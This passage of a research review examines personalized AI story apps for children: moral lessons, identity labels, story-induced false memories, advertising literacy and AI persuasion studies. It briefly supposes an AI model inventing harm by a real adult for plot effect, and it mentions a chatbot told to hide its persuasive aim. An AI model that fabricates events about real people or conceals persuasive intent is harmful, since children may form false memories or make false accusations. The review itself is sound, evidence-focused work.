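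The structure of these stories may be partly to blame. A story about learning to be kind usually needs someone to be unkind first. Cingel, who directs a media laboratory at UC Davis, notes that a 12-minute program may spend nine minutes on the problem, such as characters excluding someone, and three minutes or less on the solution. The Conversation's *How Does Children's Programming Make the Moral of the Story Stick?* adds that children tend to focus on the behavior that fills most of the program. It describes another *Clifford* episode, in which a town rejects Clifford for being too big and later welcomes him. Watching the episode did not make children more willing to play with disabled or overweight children.

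Personalization could make this problem worse. If a parent asks for a story in which Mina learns not to hit her brother, the model may write seven pages of hitting and one page of apology. Mina would hear mostly about herself hitting, and might remember those pages best. A parent can avoid some of this by asking for a short problem and a long solution, and by reading the story before sharing it with her.

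On the other hand, detailed personalization could help children apply a story's lesson by making the story more like real life. If the story takes place in Mina's upstairs hallway, she doesn't need to work out that a tunnel is like a hallway. But she may learn only to walk down that hallway, and still be just as frightened of the deep end of the swimming pool. That would be enough for a parent who wants her to go to bed, but it is narrower than the "courage" that the app's menu offers.

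Stating the lesson plainly might also help. Utne Reader reports that Mares was exploring more literal ways to describe a show's moral. A parent reading aloud can ask Mina what she thinks the story was about and correct her if she names a detail, such as the crayons, instead of the lesson.

### AI-written stories with a moral

Experiments on honesty and sharing have used printed books, slides and simple digital stories, all with texts that researchers chose in advance. Ciesielska and colleagues found no difference between paper and digital books, but their estimate was too uncertain to rule out a large advantage for either one. Results from printed books therefore may not apply to an AI story app.

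One study, *Enjoyment of AI-generated stories blending art and science* (Chen, 2025), did use an AI-written story. Chen had ChatGPT write a 467-word story about protecting the environment and presented it to 120 Chinese preschoolers aged five and six. The story was the same for every child. Right afterward, the children rated how much they had liked it by choosing one of five faces, from frowning to smiling.

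A week later, they chose faces for pictures of things like dirty water and people cleaning up, which Chen used to measure "environmental sensitivity". The week after that, they did the same for drawings of good and bad behavior, such as a man turning off the tap or leaving it running. Chen calls this measure "pro-environmental behavior", but the children only said how much they liked the drawings, and nobody observed whether they turned off taps themselves.

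Children who liked the story more also tended to give answers Chen counted as pro-environmental. The correlation was 0.28, so enjoyment accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in those answers. Chen concludes that enjoying AI-generated stories promotes environmentally friendly behavior.

The study can't support that conclusion, because it had no control group and didn't test the children before the story. Some children may have enjoyed the story because they already cared about animals and clean water. Some may also like choosing smiling faces, which would raise their scores on all three measures. Since no child heard a different story, the study can't show whether this one changed the children's attitudes, whether a story by a human author would have worked better, or whether personalization would have helped.

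More research exists on personalized stories for autistic children. Parents and teachers have long used "Social Stories", which briefly describe a situation, such as a haircut or a shared game, and explain what to expect and how to respond. These stories are often about one child's particular difficulty and take time to write, so language models are an obvious tool for writing them.

*SS-GEN* describes a system that prompts language models to write large numbers of Social Stories. People filter the results, and the developers train smaller, cheaper models on the best stories. They assess the stories' quality, which is necessary but can't show whether hearing one changes a child's behavior.

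*Technology and equity in special education* (2026) comes closer to testing effects. It evaluates two AI tools, Story Spark and TEAMIGO, with autistic children and young adolescents who also have difficulty identifying their own emotions. The researchers followed them through three months of use and for three months afterward to see whether they kept their social communication skills and used them in new situations. That kind of transfer matters here, but the tools are designed for a particular group of students to practice communication, so the results may not apply to a bedtime story about honesty.

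No published trial appears to have randomly assigned children to AI-written moral stories about either themselves or someone else and then measured their behavior. StoryBee and its competitors could run such a trial fairly easily because their apps can already produce the same story with a different hero.

### How long the effects last

Nobody knows whether the effects of moral stories on honesty last even until the next day. Right after the story, Lee and colleagues and Sai and colleagues asked children whether they had peeked. Neither team tested the children again, and both papers list this as a limitation. Liang and colleagues also asked right after the story, and Kruse and colleagues tested sharing in the same session as the reading.

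Longer programs have mostly measured behavior at the end. In the 2025 picture-book study, 60 Chinese children aged four and five read two books a week with their parents for eight weeks. Half the families, chosen at random, got books about cooperation, sharing, helping and friendship, and the other half got books about subjects like science and daily habits. The average score for helping and sharing rose from 2.00 to 2.70 in the first group and from 2.47 to 2.60 in the second.

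The difference in improvement was statistically significant, but the group with the social books had started lower and finished only slightly ahead, sharing an average of 1.04 of their seven stickers compared with 0.93 in the other group. Some of its gain may have been chance, because a group that scores unusually low on one test tends to score closer to average on the next. The researchers didn't test the children again after the program, so the small difference may have disappeared once the reading stopped.

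## Can a story change what a child believes about who they are?

A few words can change a child's self-ratings for several minutes, and a realistic story can convince a young child that something happened when it didn't. It is unknown whether such effects ever accumulate into a different identity. No published study appears to have followed identity over time in children who read personalized AI stories. The evidence comes from experiments with single words, costumes, printed stories, photographs and virtual reality, and only some of it involves stories about the child.

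### How a sense of self develops

Soon after children can recognize themselves in a mirror, they start to label themselves as big, or a girl, or good at running, and they learn many of these labels from adults. Nouns seem to have a stronger effect than descriptions of behavior. In *Carrot-Eaters and Creature-Believers* (1999), Gelman and Heyman told five- and seven-year-olds about people with unusual habits, such as a girl who eats a lot of carrots. The children expected the habit to last longer if the girl was called "a carrot-eater" than if they heard that she ate carrots whenever she could. A story that calls Mina "a brave girl" could give her a label as soon as she can follow the story, at about two or three.

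Around the same age, parents start talking with their children about past events. Robyn Fivush, a psychologist at Emory University, has found that some parents ask open questions and add details, such as how it felt when Grandpa came to help, while others repeat one question until they get the answer. Children whose parents add more detail go on to tell fuller stories about their own lives.

There is experimental evidence that this kind of talk affects children years later. Reese and Newcombe (2007) taught some of the 115 mothers in their study to talk with their toddlers in the more detailed way. When Mitchell and Reese (2022) interviewed the children as teenagers, those whose mothers were trained explained more clearly how a turning point had changed them and reported fewer symptoms of depression. But those mothers and children had talked about real events. An AI story about Mina's day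 could give her and her mother more to discuss, or it could replace the discussion.

Young children can describe one event well, but they seldom connect events into a life story. Habermas and Bluck (2000), in *Getting a Life*, argue that this takes four skills, which mostly develop in adolescence: putting events in order, knowing what a biography normally includes, explaining how one event led to another or changed the person, and finding a theme that runs through several events. The psychologist Dan McAdams describes a similar progression, in which a young child is an "actor" with traits, an older child is also an "agent" with goals, and a teenager becomes the "author" of a narrative identity.

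A bedtime story therefore can't rewrite a five-year-old's life story, because she doesn't have one yet, but it could supply some of the material for one. Bauer and Larkina (2014) recorded three-year-olds talking with their mothers about recent events, then tested different groups of them at later ages. Those tested between five and seven remembered more than 60 percent of the events, while those tested at eight or nine remembered about 35 percent. If Mina's parents save a picture book about her day at nursery, she can still read it at 15, when she will probably have forgotten the day.

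### Being "a helper"

*“Helping” Versus “Being a Helper”* (Bryan, Master and Walton, 2014) reports the best-known experiment on labels, which tested 149 children aged three to six. An experimenter talked to some of them about children who "help" and to others about children who are "helpers", changing only the form of the word. The children then played with toys and had four chances to stop and help, for example by picking up spilled crayons.

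*Want a Young Child to "Help" or "Be a Helper"?* (Society for Research in Child Development, 2014) reports that children who had heard "helper" helped significantly more. Those who had heard "help" helped no more than children who had not heard the experimenter mention helping. Bryan suggests that the noun makes helping seem to reflect well on who the child is. Tasimi and Young (2016) cite the experiment as evidence that children actively manage their moral identities.

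Calling children "helpers" can backfire when they have a setback. *Growth mindset doesn't only apply to learning* (Young, 2018) describes two studies by Emily Foster-Hanson and colleagues. In the first, 139 four- and five-year-olds acted out scenes with puppets, one of which represented the child. This is the closest research on labels comes to a personalized story, since the child watches a version of herself in an invented scene. After the child's puppet had a setback, such as knocking over a cup of crayons while tidying up, children who had heard "helper" felt more negative about helping than those who had heard "help".

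In the second study, 75 children experienced real setbacks, according to Teachers College, Columbia University's *How you label children's prosocial action may affect their beliefs and behaviors*. An experimenter asked each child to put away a box, but the bottom was loose, and ping-pong balls fell all over the floor. A toy truck came apart when the child picked it up. Afterward, the "helpers" were less likely than the other children to volunteer for two tasks that took some effort. They were more likely to pick up crayons that they could then use themselves, which was easy and almost certain to go well.

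Among the children who refused both harder tasks, the "helpers" also rated their own helping ability lower. This is a measured change in what children thought of themselves, but it came minutes after the setback, and the experimenter had reacted without emotion. Young points out that a parent might comfort the child and say the job was tricky, which could reduce or remove the effect.

In most bedtime stories, the hero succeeds by the last page. If a child named Mina hears in a story that she is "a brave girl" and then runs back out of a dark hallway, she may conclude that she isn't brave. The sentence "Mina took three steps" describes something she can try again the next night. Parents could ask an app to describe what the hero does rather than what kind of child she is, although nobody appears to have tested whether this wording makes a difference in a story.

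Children may also learn what they are like from their own choices. In an experiment by Chernyak and Kushnir (2013), preschoolers who had chosen to give away something they could have kept later shared more with someone new. The researchers suggest that children infer they are generous from freely making a difficult choice. If a character named after a child called Mina gives away her crayons in an AI story, the real Mina has neither made that choice nor lost any crayons. Letting her decide what happens in the story would make the choice hers, but she still wouldn't have to give anything up.

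### Pretending to be Batman

A story can also give a child a role to play. In *The “Batman Effect”* (2017), Rachel White and colleagues gave 180 children aged four and six a dull computer task. The children had to press the space bar when they saw a picture of cheese and do nothing when they saw a cat (Jarrett, 2017, *Pretending to be Batman helps kids stay on task*). The task lasted ten minutes, but they could leave at any time to play a game on a nearby iPad.

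Once a minute, a recorded voice asked the children a question. The first group's question used "I", the second group's used the child's own name, as in "Is James working hard?", and the third group's used a character's name, as in "Is Batman working hard?" Children in the third group chose to be Batman, Bob the Builder, Rapunzel or Dora the Explorer, and had a prop such as a cape.

The six-year-olds who were pretending spent about 55 percent of the time on the task, compared with about 35 percent for those who thought of themselves as "I". For four-year-olds, the figures were about 32 percent and just over 20 percent. Children who heard their own names fell in between at both ages. An earlier experiment with 96 children aged three and five, *What would Batman do?* (2016), found the same order on tests of self-control, but the effect came from the five-year-olds.

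A personalized story usually describes the child by name, as the voice did when it asked about James. These results suggest that this may help a little, but that pretending to be an admired character helps more. If so, a story about a hero Mina can pretend to be might help her persevere more than a story about Mina herself.

However, the Batman group differed from the other children in several ways. White's team thinks pretending gave the children some distance from the boring task, but Jarrett notes that it may just have made the task more fun, or that the children may have taken on some of Batman's qualities. The experiment measured what the children did only while they were pretending. To show a change in identity, researchers would have to test them again after they stopped pretending.

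### When a story becomes a memory

Memories don't include a reliable record of where they came from. In *The Development and Correction of Children's False Memories*, Otgaar, Howe and Bücken describe the "source monitoring" theory, which holds that people judge a memory's source by what the memory is like. They tend to think an event happened if the memory is full of sights, sounds and places, and that they imagined it if the memory mostly contains traces of their own thinking. Mistakes are likely when an imagined event is as vivid as a real one, and young children make more of them.

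*Children's eyewitness reports after exposure to misinformation from parents* (Poole and Lindsay, 2001) describes an experiment that came close to a personalized bedtime story. In it, 114 children aged three to eight visited "Mr. Science", who showed each of them four demonstrations, such as floating a paper clip with a magnet. About three months later, their parents read them a story about the visit.

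The sample stories in Poole and Lindsay's *Supplementary Report* use the child's name and many accurate details, such as the room's candy machine and a tomato-shaped timer. They describe two demonstrations the child had seen and two the child had not, and nothing in the text marks any of it as invented. An interviewer then asked about each demonstration, including some that were in neither the visit nor the story. Each time the child said yes, the interviewer also asked whether the demonstration had really happened.

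| Age | Said yes to a demonstration from neither the visit nor the story | Said yes to one that was only in the story | Still said it had really happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 24% | 63% | 55% |
| 5–6 | 13% | 51% | 26% |
| 7–8 | 8% | 35% | 15% |

The first column of percentages shows how often children said yes when they had no reason to. The story raised the rate by at least 27 points at every age. Asking the older children where the memory came from removed more than half of their errors, but it barely helped the three- and four-year-olds.

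Some children may have said yes just to be agreeable. But many brought up invented events when the interviewer simply asked them to describe the visit. A parent would have trouble spotting these errors, because the children described demonstrations they had only heard about at the same length as ones they had seen. Only 23 of the 114 children mentioned the story while talking about the visit, and only seven used it to explain that an event hadn't happened.

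Each story also described an unpleasant touch that never happened. Mr. Science either wiped the child's face with a cloth that tasted "really yucky" or pressed a sticker hard onto the child's tummy. When the interviewer asked about it, 35 to 39 percent of the children in each age group said it had happened. An AI model that makes a plot more exciting by having a real adult do something rough or frightening could therefore lead a child to make a false accusation.

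Suppose Mina stood at the bottom of the big climbing frame at nursery on Tuesday, cried, and went home early with Grandpa. Her mother types this into an app that turns a child's day into a story, and she asks for a happy ending. In the story, Mina stands at the bottom of the same frame in her red glasses. Theo climbs up first and holds out his hand, and Mina reaches the top while the other children clap. Mina asks for the story every night that week.

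Three months later, Mina's mother reads her the saved story again, and the next day her aunt asks whether she has ever climbed the big frame. Mina remembers the blue bars she saw that Tuesday and being frightened, but she also remembers Theo's hand from an illustration and the clapping that the story made up. To answer correctly, she has to work out which memories came from the nursery and which came from the book. If the results for Mr. Science carry over, a five-year-old has about an even chance of saying yes. If her aunt then asks, "Did that really happen, or was it in your story?", Mina may well correct herself.

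The false memory might do her good, since a child who believes she has climbed the frame once may be more willing to try. But she would lose a true memory in which she was scared and her grandfather came to get her. The false memory could also be unfair to someone else. If the model had written that Theo pushed her off the frame, to create a problem for the plot, she might still blame him months later.

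A dragon at the top of the frame would give Mina a useful clue, because children generally accept plausible suggestions more easily than implausible ones. Otgaar and colleagues describe an experiment by Pezdek and Hodge in which researchers told 39 children that they had once been lost in a shopping mall and had undergone an unpleasant medical procedure. Fourteen of the children "remembered" only getting lost, and one "remembered" only the procedure.

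### Pictures of things that never happened

Pictures can make even unlikely events believable. Strange, Sutherland and Garry (2006) showed six- and ten-year-olds doctored photographs of themselves riding in a hot-air balloon and having tea with Prince Charles. The researchers had chosen the tea because it was implausible, but over three interviews the children were as likely to form false memories of it as of the balloon ride.

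A genuine photograph can have a similar effect. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, describes an experiment in which researchers suggested to adults that they had once played a prank with slime at school. Of those who also received a real class photo from the right year, 65 percent formed a false memory, compared with 23 percent of those who received no photo. The photo gave people real faces to imagine in the scene, though it didn't show the prank. An app that uses a photo of Mina's nursery might similarly help her imagine a made-up scene.

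Moving images of themselves may also give children false memories. Segovia and Bailenson (2009) assigned 55 preschool and elementary school children to one of four groups. The children imagined an unusual event, watched a virtual version of themselves doing it, watched a virtual version of another child doing it, or sat idle. The researchers questioned them right afterward and again about five days later. In PBS's *Seeing is believing*, Bailenson says that elementary school children watched virtual doubles of themselves swim with whales, and that half of the children had formed false memories a week later.

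Among the elementary school children, both imagining the event and watching themselves produced significantly more false memories than sitting idle. The preschoolers were about equally likely to form false memories in all four conditions. Each condition had only about seven children from each age group, so the experiment could easily have missed real differences. Imagining the event produced false memories without the technology, so a parent who says "close your eyes and picture yourself with the whales" might have as much effect.

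The research on AI images has tested adults. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and their colleagues showed 200 people a set of images and later showed them either the same images or AI-altered versions. People who saw videos that AI had made from AI-edited images reported the most false memories, about twice as many as people who saw the originals again. But the images weren't from the participants' own lives, so the experiment tested their memory for pictures they had just seen, not for their own past.

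Most illustrations in AI storybooks look like drawings, which should make them less convincing than doctored photographs. But the more realistically a product depicts a real child in a real place, the more its pictures will resemble the photographs in these experiments.

Psychologists disagree about how easily people acquire false memories of entire events. *People Likely Aren't as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought* (2025) revisits the original "lost in the mall" experiment, in which a quarter of the 24 participants partially or fully remembered the false event. Otgaar and colleagues cite a later reanalysis of several such experiments that found a rate between 30 and almost 50 percent. Brewin and Andrews, who reviewed much of the same research in 2017, concluded that only about 15 percent of participants had full memories. Others had something weaker, such as a vague image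 or a belief that the event must have happened, and about half had no memory of it.

The dispute is mostly about events from the distant past that researchers suggested to adults. It matters less for a story that changes part of something a four-year-old really did. The children had really visited Mr. Science, and the story only had to add something to the visit. The evidence that this works on young children is good, but the researchers followed them for only about a month after the story, which is too short to tell whether a false memory lasts long enough to become part of a life story.

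### Self-importance

Kucirkova worries that personalized books could make children more self-centered. Children who star in every story may come to expect it, and they spend less time imagining being someone else. In a 2019 article on storybooks and empathy, Kucirkova argued that children need practice in understanding characters unlike them, because empathy for similar people comes more easily.

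The concern is reasonable, but there is little direct evidence for it. Children talk more about themselves when they read personalized books, which could show self-centeredness or just be a sensible response to seeing their own photo. In a very small experiment by Kruse and colleagues, putting a child's name in a story about sharing did not significantly reduce sharing, which is mildly reassuring.

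The best-known research on how children become self-important is about parents, so it applies to personalized stories only by analogy. In *Origins of Narcissism in Children*, Brummelman and colleagues (2015) surveyed 565 Dutch children, aged seven to eleven at the start, and their parents four times, six months apart. Children whose parents considered them more special than other children tended to become more narcissistic. Those whose parents showed them warmth tended to develop higher self-esteem but not more narcissism.

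A parent's belief that a child is superior probably affects many conversations a day, while a story lasts ten minutes. The study was also observational, so inherited personality or another factor may explain part of the link. Still, it suggests that being the hero may matter less than how the hero compares with everyone else. In a story where Mina apologizes to Theo, she is the main character but isn't shown as better than he is. A story in which Mina is the only child in the kingdom clever enough to save everyone is closer to what the Dutch parents believed.

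An experiment on exaggerated praise supports the same distinction. Brummelman and colleagues (2014) had 240 children copy a Van Gogh painting, then gave some of them a note, supposedly from a professional painter, that called their drawing either beautiful or "incredibly beautiful". When the children then chose what to draw next, those with low self-esteem tended to pick easier drawings after exaggerated praise than after ordinary praise, while those with high self-esteem picked harder ones.

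The praise was written and came from a stranger, as it would in an AI story. But the children had just made a real drawing, whereas Mina would be praised for something she never did. Extravagant praise could discourage insecure children in particular, yet their parents might be the most tempted to request it.

### Mirrors and windows

Some children rarely get to be the hero of a story. Rudine Sims Bishop, a scholar of children's literature, wrote in 1990 that books can be mirrors, in which readers see people like themselves, and windows, through which they see other lives. She argued that children who find no mirrors, or only distorted ones, learn that society doesn't value them. The Cooperative Children's Book Center in Wisconsin found that in 2018, half of the main characters in American children's books were white and 27 percent were animals or objects. Ten percent were Black, 5 percent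 were Latino and 1 percent were Native American.

Personalized stories could help most here. Publishers may never print a picture book about a girl with hearing aids who lives with two grandmothers and speaks Tamil at home, but an app can produce one in minutes. However, if the model relies mainly on stereotypes about her culture, the story may show a version of her family that she doesn't recognize.

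Bishop also warned that children from dominant groups who see only themselves in books may develop an exaggerated idea of their own importance. The same could happen to any child whose app puts her in every story. But a story with her in it can also show her other people's lives if the plot depends on understanding someone whose life is different from hers.

Some evidence suggests that stories about friendship could change children's attitudes toward other groups. Cameron, Rutland and colleagues (2006) gave British children aged five to eleven stories about friendships between British children and refugees, once a week for six weeks. Afterward, these children had more positive attitudes toward refugees than children who had not read the stories. The readers were not the heroes of the stories, so the experiment did not test whether personalization would increase or weaken the effect.

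Few researchers have measured whether personalized books improve self-esteem. *A Personalized Development of Self-Concept for Beginning Readers* (DeMoulin, 1999) reported that kindergartners' self-concept scores rose in a program built around a printed personalized book, *I Like Me!* But the book's message was that children should like themselves, so they may have given more positive answers because they had just learned which answers adults wanted. The study also can't separate the effect of personalization from the effects of the message and the teachers' attention.

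The evidence that representation affects self-esteem comes mainly from other media. Martins and Harrison (2012) followed about 400 Black and white American children for a year. Those who watched more television tended to end up with lower self-esteem, except for white boys, whose self-esteem tended to be higher. The researchers suggest this is because white boys saw more heroes like themselves. That explanation is plausible but untested, because the researchers didn't record which programs the children watched. No one appears to have properly measured whether a personalized AI story makes a child feel more at home in a school or a country.

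Another reason for therapists to use stories about a child's difficulties is that a story lets the child think about a fear from a safe distance. Lewis and colleagues (2015) tested one such story with nine children aged five to seven who had a phobia of the dark. For four weeks, their parents read them *Uncle Lightfoot*, a book about a boy who learns not to fear the dark, and played the games it describes with them. Eight of the nine improved substantially.

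That is encouraging for Mina and her hallway, although the study was tiny and the games gave the children real practice in dark rooms. The book was also about another boy. Putting Mina in it might make the advice easier to apply, or it might remove the distance that made the fear bearable. To keep that distance, therapists who write stories for particular children often make the hero an animal or an invented child with the same problem.

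Among these studies, only the project that trained mothers to talk about the past followed children from their early years into their teens. AI story apps are only a few years old, so nobody could yet have followed a child from hearing a first personalized story at age four to telling a life story at 16. The mothers' project shows that such a study is possible. Researchers could now assign families to AI stories about the child's own day, AI stories about an invented child, or ordinary conversation about the day, and record what really happened. In the late 2030s, they could ask the children to describe the turning points in their lives and check how many came from a story.

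## How easily are children persuaded, and does personalized AI text persuade more?

Most children under about eight don't realize that an advertiser wants to persuade them, and many older children who do realize it still end up wanting the product. AI-written text can change adults' minds, but personalizing it usually makes it little or no more persuasive. No published experiment appears to have tested AI persuasion on children, so any estimate of a personalized story's effect on them has to draw on research on children and advertising and research on adults and AI.

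Advertising is an imperfect comparison for personalized stories. A parent who asks for a story about sharing is also trying to persuade the child, and few people would object. Advertising research applies more closely to messages the parent didn't choose, such as a lesson the model adds by default or a branded cereal on the hero's breakfast table.

### How children learn to recognize persuasion

Marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright introduced the persuasion knowledge model in 1994. They proposed that people gradually learn what persuaders want and which tactics they use, then draw on this knowledge to decide how to respond. An adult who reads "only two left in stock" may suspect that the shop is trying to rush the sale. Researchers later extended the model to children and adolescents, according to *Effects of social media sponsorship disclosure on adolescents’ advertising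 literacy*.

Children learn how advertising works in pieces. *Advertising and Young People's Critical Reasoning Abilities* (Packer, Croker et al., 2022) distinguishes between recognizing an advertisement, understanding that someone wants to sell a product ("selling intent"), and understanding that someone wants to change how the viewer thinks about it ("persuasive intent"). Children also have to learn that an advertisement's claims may be biased.

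Wilcox, Kunkel and colleagues (2004) reviewed the research for the American Psychological Association in *Report of the APA Task Force on Advertising and Children*. They concluded that children under four or five can't consistently tell commercials from programs, even when the channel announces a break. Children of four or five usually can, but they go by surface differences, such as commercials being shorter or funnier. Until at least age seven or eight, most children don't recognize persuasive intent and can't correct for an advertiser's bias. Younger children accept most claims in commercials as true. Seeing a commercial once can make a child prefer a product, and repetition strengthens the preference.

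Many children still lack this understanding well after eight. When Oates, Blades and Gunter (2001) asked children about advertising, no six-year-olds, a quarter of eight-year-olds and only a third of 10-year-olds mentioned persuasion, according to *Children and commercial communications* (2014), a review from an advertising trade body. Children may understand more than they can put into words, but in an Australian experiment that Packer and colleagues review, only 40 percent of 11- and 12-year-olds understood the persuasive intent of a McDonald's commercial.

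At five, Mina can probably tell a commercial from a cartoon because the commercial is shorter. Length doesn't help her spot a persuasive message in a bedtime story, because the message is part of the plot.

### Why persuasion knowledge often fails to protect

Esther Rozendaal and colleagues argued in 2011 that children who understand advertising often don't use that knowledge while watching it. *Strengthening Children’s Advertising Defenses*, a later paper from the same group, explains that modern advertising works largely through feelings, and that children's thinking is not yet mature enough to recall what they know without prompting. A 10-year-old might be able to explain in class what a cereal company wants, but not think about that while playing the company's game.

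Children need more than knowledge to resist persuasion. *It's Just Addictive People That Make Addictive Videos* describes a model of food marketing in which a child must notice the advertising, understand its intent, be able to resist it and want to resist it. A child is especially unlikely to want to resist a bedtime story. Mina, for example, asked for the story, is enjoying it and trusts the person reading it.

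Packer and colleagues combined nine experiments with children and teenagers and found that advertising improved their attitudes toward a product or brand by about *d* = 0.40. In their wider review of 38 articles, understanding advertising better did not protect young people from this effect. Individual experiments have had mixed results. In a Belgian experiment with 125 children aged 11 to 14, those without persuasion knowledge came to like a popsicle brand more than those who had it. In another experiment, with 180 children aged 7 to 12, understanding the advertising was unrelated to how much they liked the brand.

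The kind of intent a child recognizes may also matter. *Disclosing Influencer Marketing on YouTube to Children* found that children's understanding that a video was selling something affected how persuasive it was, but their understanding that it was trying to change their thoughts and feelings did not. The researchers suggest that children of that age may not fully grasp the second kind of intent. A moral story usually tries to change thoughts and feelings without selling anything, so even a child who understands what commercials are for may not be wary of it.

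A warning can help adults resist a chatbot's attempts to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,500 people in Britain talked with a chatbot that argued for an assigned position. Disclosing the chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. One version of the disclosure quoted the chatbot's instruction to hide its goal.

Van Reijmersdal and van Dam (2020), in *How Age and Disclosures of Sponsored Influencer Videos Affect Adolescents’ Knowledge*, tested 406 adolescents. A notice that a video contained advertising was enough to activate persuasion knowledge in those aged 15 and 16, but those aged 12 to 14 also needed to be told the advertising's purpose. A label on a story app would presumably help a five-year-old even less.

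### Messages inside games and videos

Advertising is harder to spot when it is part of the entertainment. In *Testing the Effectiveness of a Disclosure in Activating Children’s Advertising Literacy*, Hoek, Rozendaal and colleagues (2020) note that children and adolescents often can't tell whether a video blog contains advertising, and that when they can't, they are unlikely to use what they know about advertising.

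The same is true of "advergames", which companies build around a product. In an experiment that Packer and colleagues review, 940 British children aged six to 14 saw a Coco Pops commercial during a television clip, played a Coco Pops game or saw no advertising. The children who watched the commercial showed more persuasion knowledge than those who played the game, but the players liked the brand more. The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because the commercial lasted 19 seconds and the game lasted 10 minutes, though a bedtime story lasts about as long as the game.

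Hidden messages don't always work. Two Austrian experiments in the same review showed children film clips containing a snack: 121 children saw cheese balls in an *Alvin and the Chipmunks* film, and 363 saw M&M's in a *Smurfs* film. Neither clip made children like the brand more, even when a Smurf handled the M&M's. The children may not have paid attention to the snack. By the same reasoning, a cereal brand on Mina's breakfast table might not affect her, while a story about her search for the last box of that cereal would be much more like the game.

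A story's moral is harder for a child to miss than a branded snack in the story, because the plot depends on the moral, but it is also harder to recognize as a message. For example, a story whose hero always solves her problems without asking a grown-up can suggest that children shouldn't ask for help. A child who has learned to be suspicious of logos and product names won't find any in that story.

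### Absorption in a story

Narrative transportation, or absorption in a story, can affect even readers who know that the story has a message. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) had adults read a story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Readers who felt more absorbed tended to hold beliefs that fit the story, such as that psychiatric patients should have less freedom. They also marked fewer passages as false when asked to find false ones. Whether the researchers presented the story as fact or fiction made no difference.

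People may become absorbed more easily in a story that matches what they already believe, which could explain part of the link between absorption and weaker criticism. But if absorption does weaken criticism, a gripping story could persuade even adults who have the persuasion knowledge that children lack.

Researchers seem to have rarely, if ever, measured narrative transportation in young children. The usual method is a questionnaire about things like how clearly the reader pictured the scene, which a four-year-old can't answer. The closest result in the review by Packer and colleagues comes from an Austrian experiment with 149 children aged seven to 10, some of whom played a Nesquik cereal game for 10 minutes. Children with more persuasion knowledge were generally better at identifying the commercial content, but feeling "present" in the game overrode this advantage.

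This is some evidence that absorption can stop children from using knowledge they have, although feeling present in a game differs from being absorbed in a story, and these children were older than most children who listen to bedtime stories. Absorption may make less difference to a five-year-old, who has too little of that knowledge to argue with the story anyway.

### How far children trust machines

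An AI story also comes from a machine, and children's trust in machines changes as they grow. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) reports that younger children respond strongly to features that make a machine seem human. It cites Hoehl and colleagues, who found that older children are less susceptible to these features but more likely to trust the information a machine provides. A warm synthetic voice might therefore matter more to a four-year-old than to a ten-year-old, who might be readier to believe the facts in the story.

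Even very young children trust a reliable computer more than an unreliable one, and school-age children are more skeptical than adults of robots that make mistakes. But they have to notice the mistakes, which is hard in fiction because almost anything can happen in it. If Grandpa is afraid of the dark in one of Mina's stories, she can't tell whether he really was unless she asks him.

Ozturk and colleagues also had 115 children and teenagers build their own chatbots. Students aged 10 to 13 made their chatbots sound significantly more confident than students aged 14 to 18 did, though this comparison is tentative because the two groups had only 24 and 15 students. Some students deliberately built chatbots that gave wrong answers and still called them trustworthy because they worked as intended. If younger children do associate confidence with trust, storybooks have an advantage in persuading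 them, because a narrator almost never expresses doubt.

All this assumes that the child knows a machine wrote the story. When a parent reads it aloud, a young child may believe it because the parent said it. Having a beloved character or robot tell the story raises other questions about trust.

### Do personal details make AI text more persuasive?

Researchers have run much larger experiments on AI persuasion with adults. AI text can almost certainly persuade them, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that it can do so more effectively than expert persuaders. It is less clear whether AI text persuades better when it includes or reflects personal details, partly because researchers have measured persuasion in different ways.

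Early results suggested that personalization could make AI text more persuasive. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven small studies with 1,788 people in total. In one, 120 adults compared pairs of AI-written iPhone ads, such as one for enthusiastic extraverts and one for quiet, reserved people. Extraverts tended to prefer the ad written for extraverts. Preferences also matched personality for openness and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness. The pattern held in a repeat with 471 people, even when the researchers explained that AI had written the ads to suit different personalities. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) also found that political ads were more persuasive when tailored to personality.

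In the iPhone studies, however, people rated two ads against each other. Their ratings are good evidence about which ads appeal to whom, but they don't show that a tailored ad persuades more people than a generic one.

Hackenburg and Margetts tested this more directly in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024). They asked 8,587 American adults for details such as their age, job, religion and party. Most then read one 200-word message by GPT-4 in favor of a political position. The model had tailored the message to some of the reader's real details or to false ones, or had written it for people in general. A control group read nothing. The table gives the increase in support over the control group, in percentage points.

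| Issue | Tailored to real details | Not tailored | Tailored to false details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

The tailored messages were no more persuasive on average than the generic ones, and they were significantly less persuasive on two issues. Tailoring to nine personal details worked no better than tailoring to one. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the model may have relied on crude ideas of what someone like a religious Democrat wants to hear. An app given only a child's age, sex and hometown could have the same problem.

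Teeny and Matz objected that the experiment did not prove personalization ineffective. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed and said they expected future experiments to find some advantage. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage, with messages customized to the reader about as persuasive as a generic message.

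*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), a widely cited experiment, seemed to show a large benefit from personalization. In it, 900 people debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms, each for about 10 minutes against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, job status and politics. GPT-4 with these details was more persuasive than human opponents without them 64 percent of the time, leaving aside ties. Without the details, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than a human.

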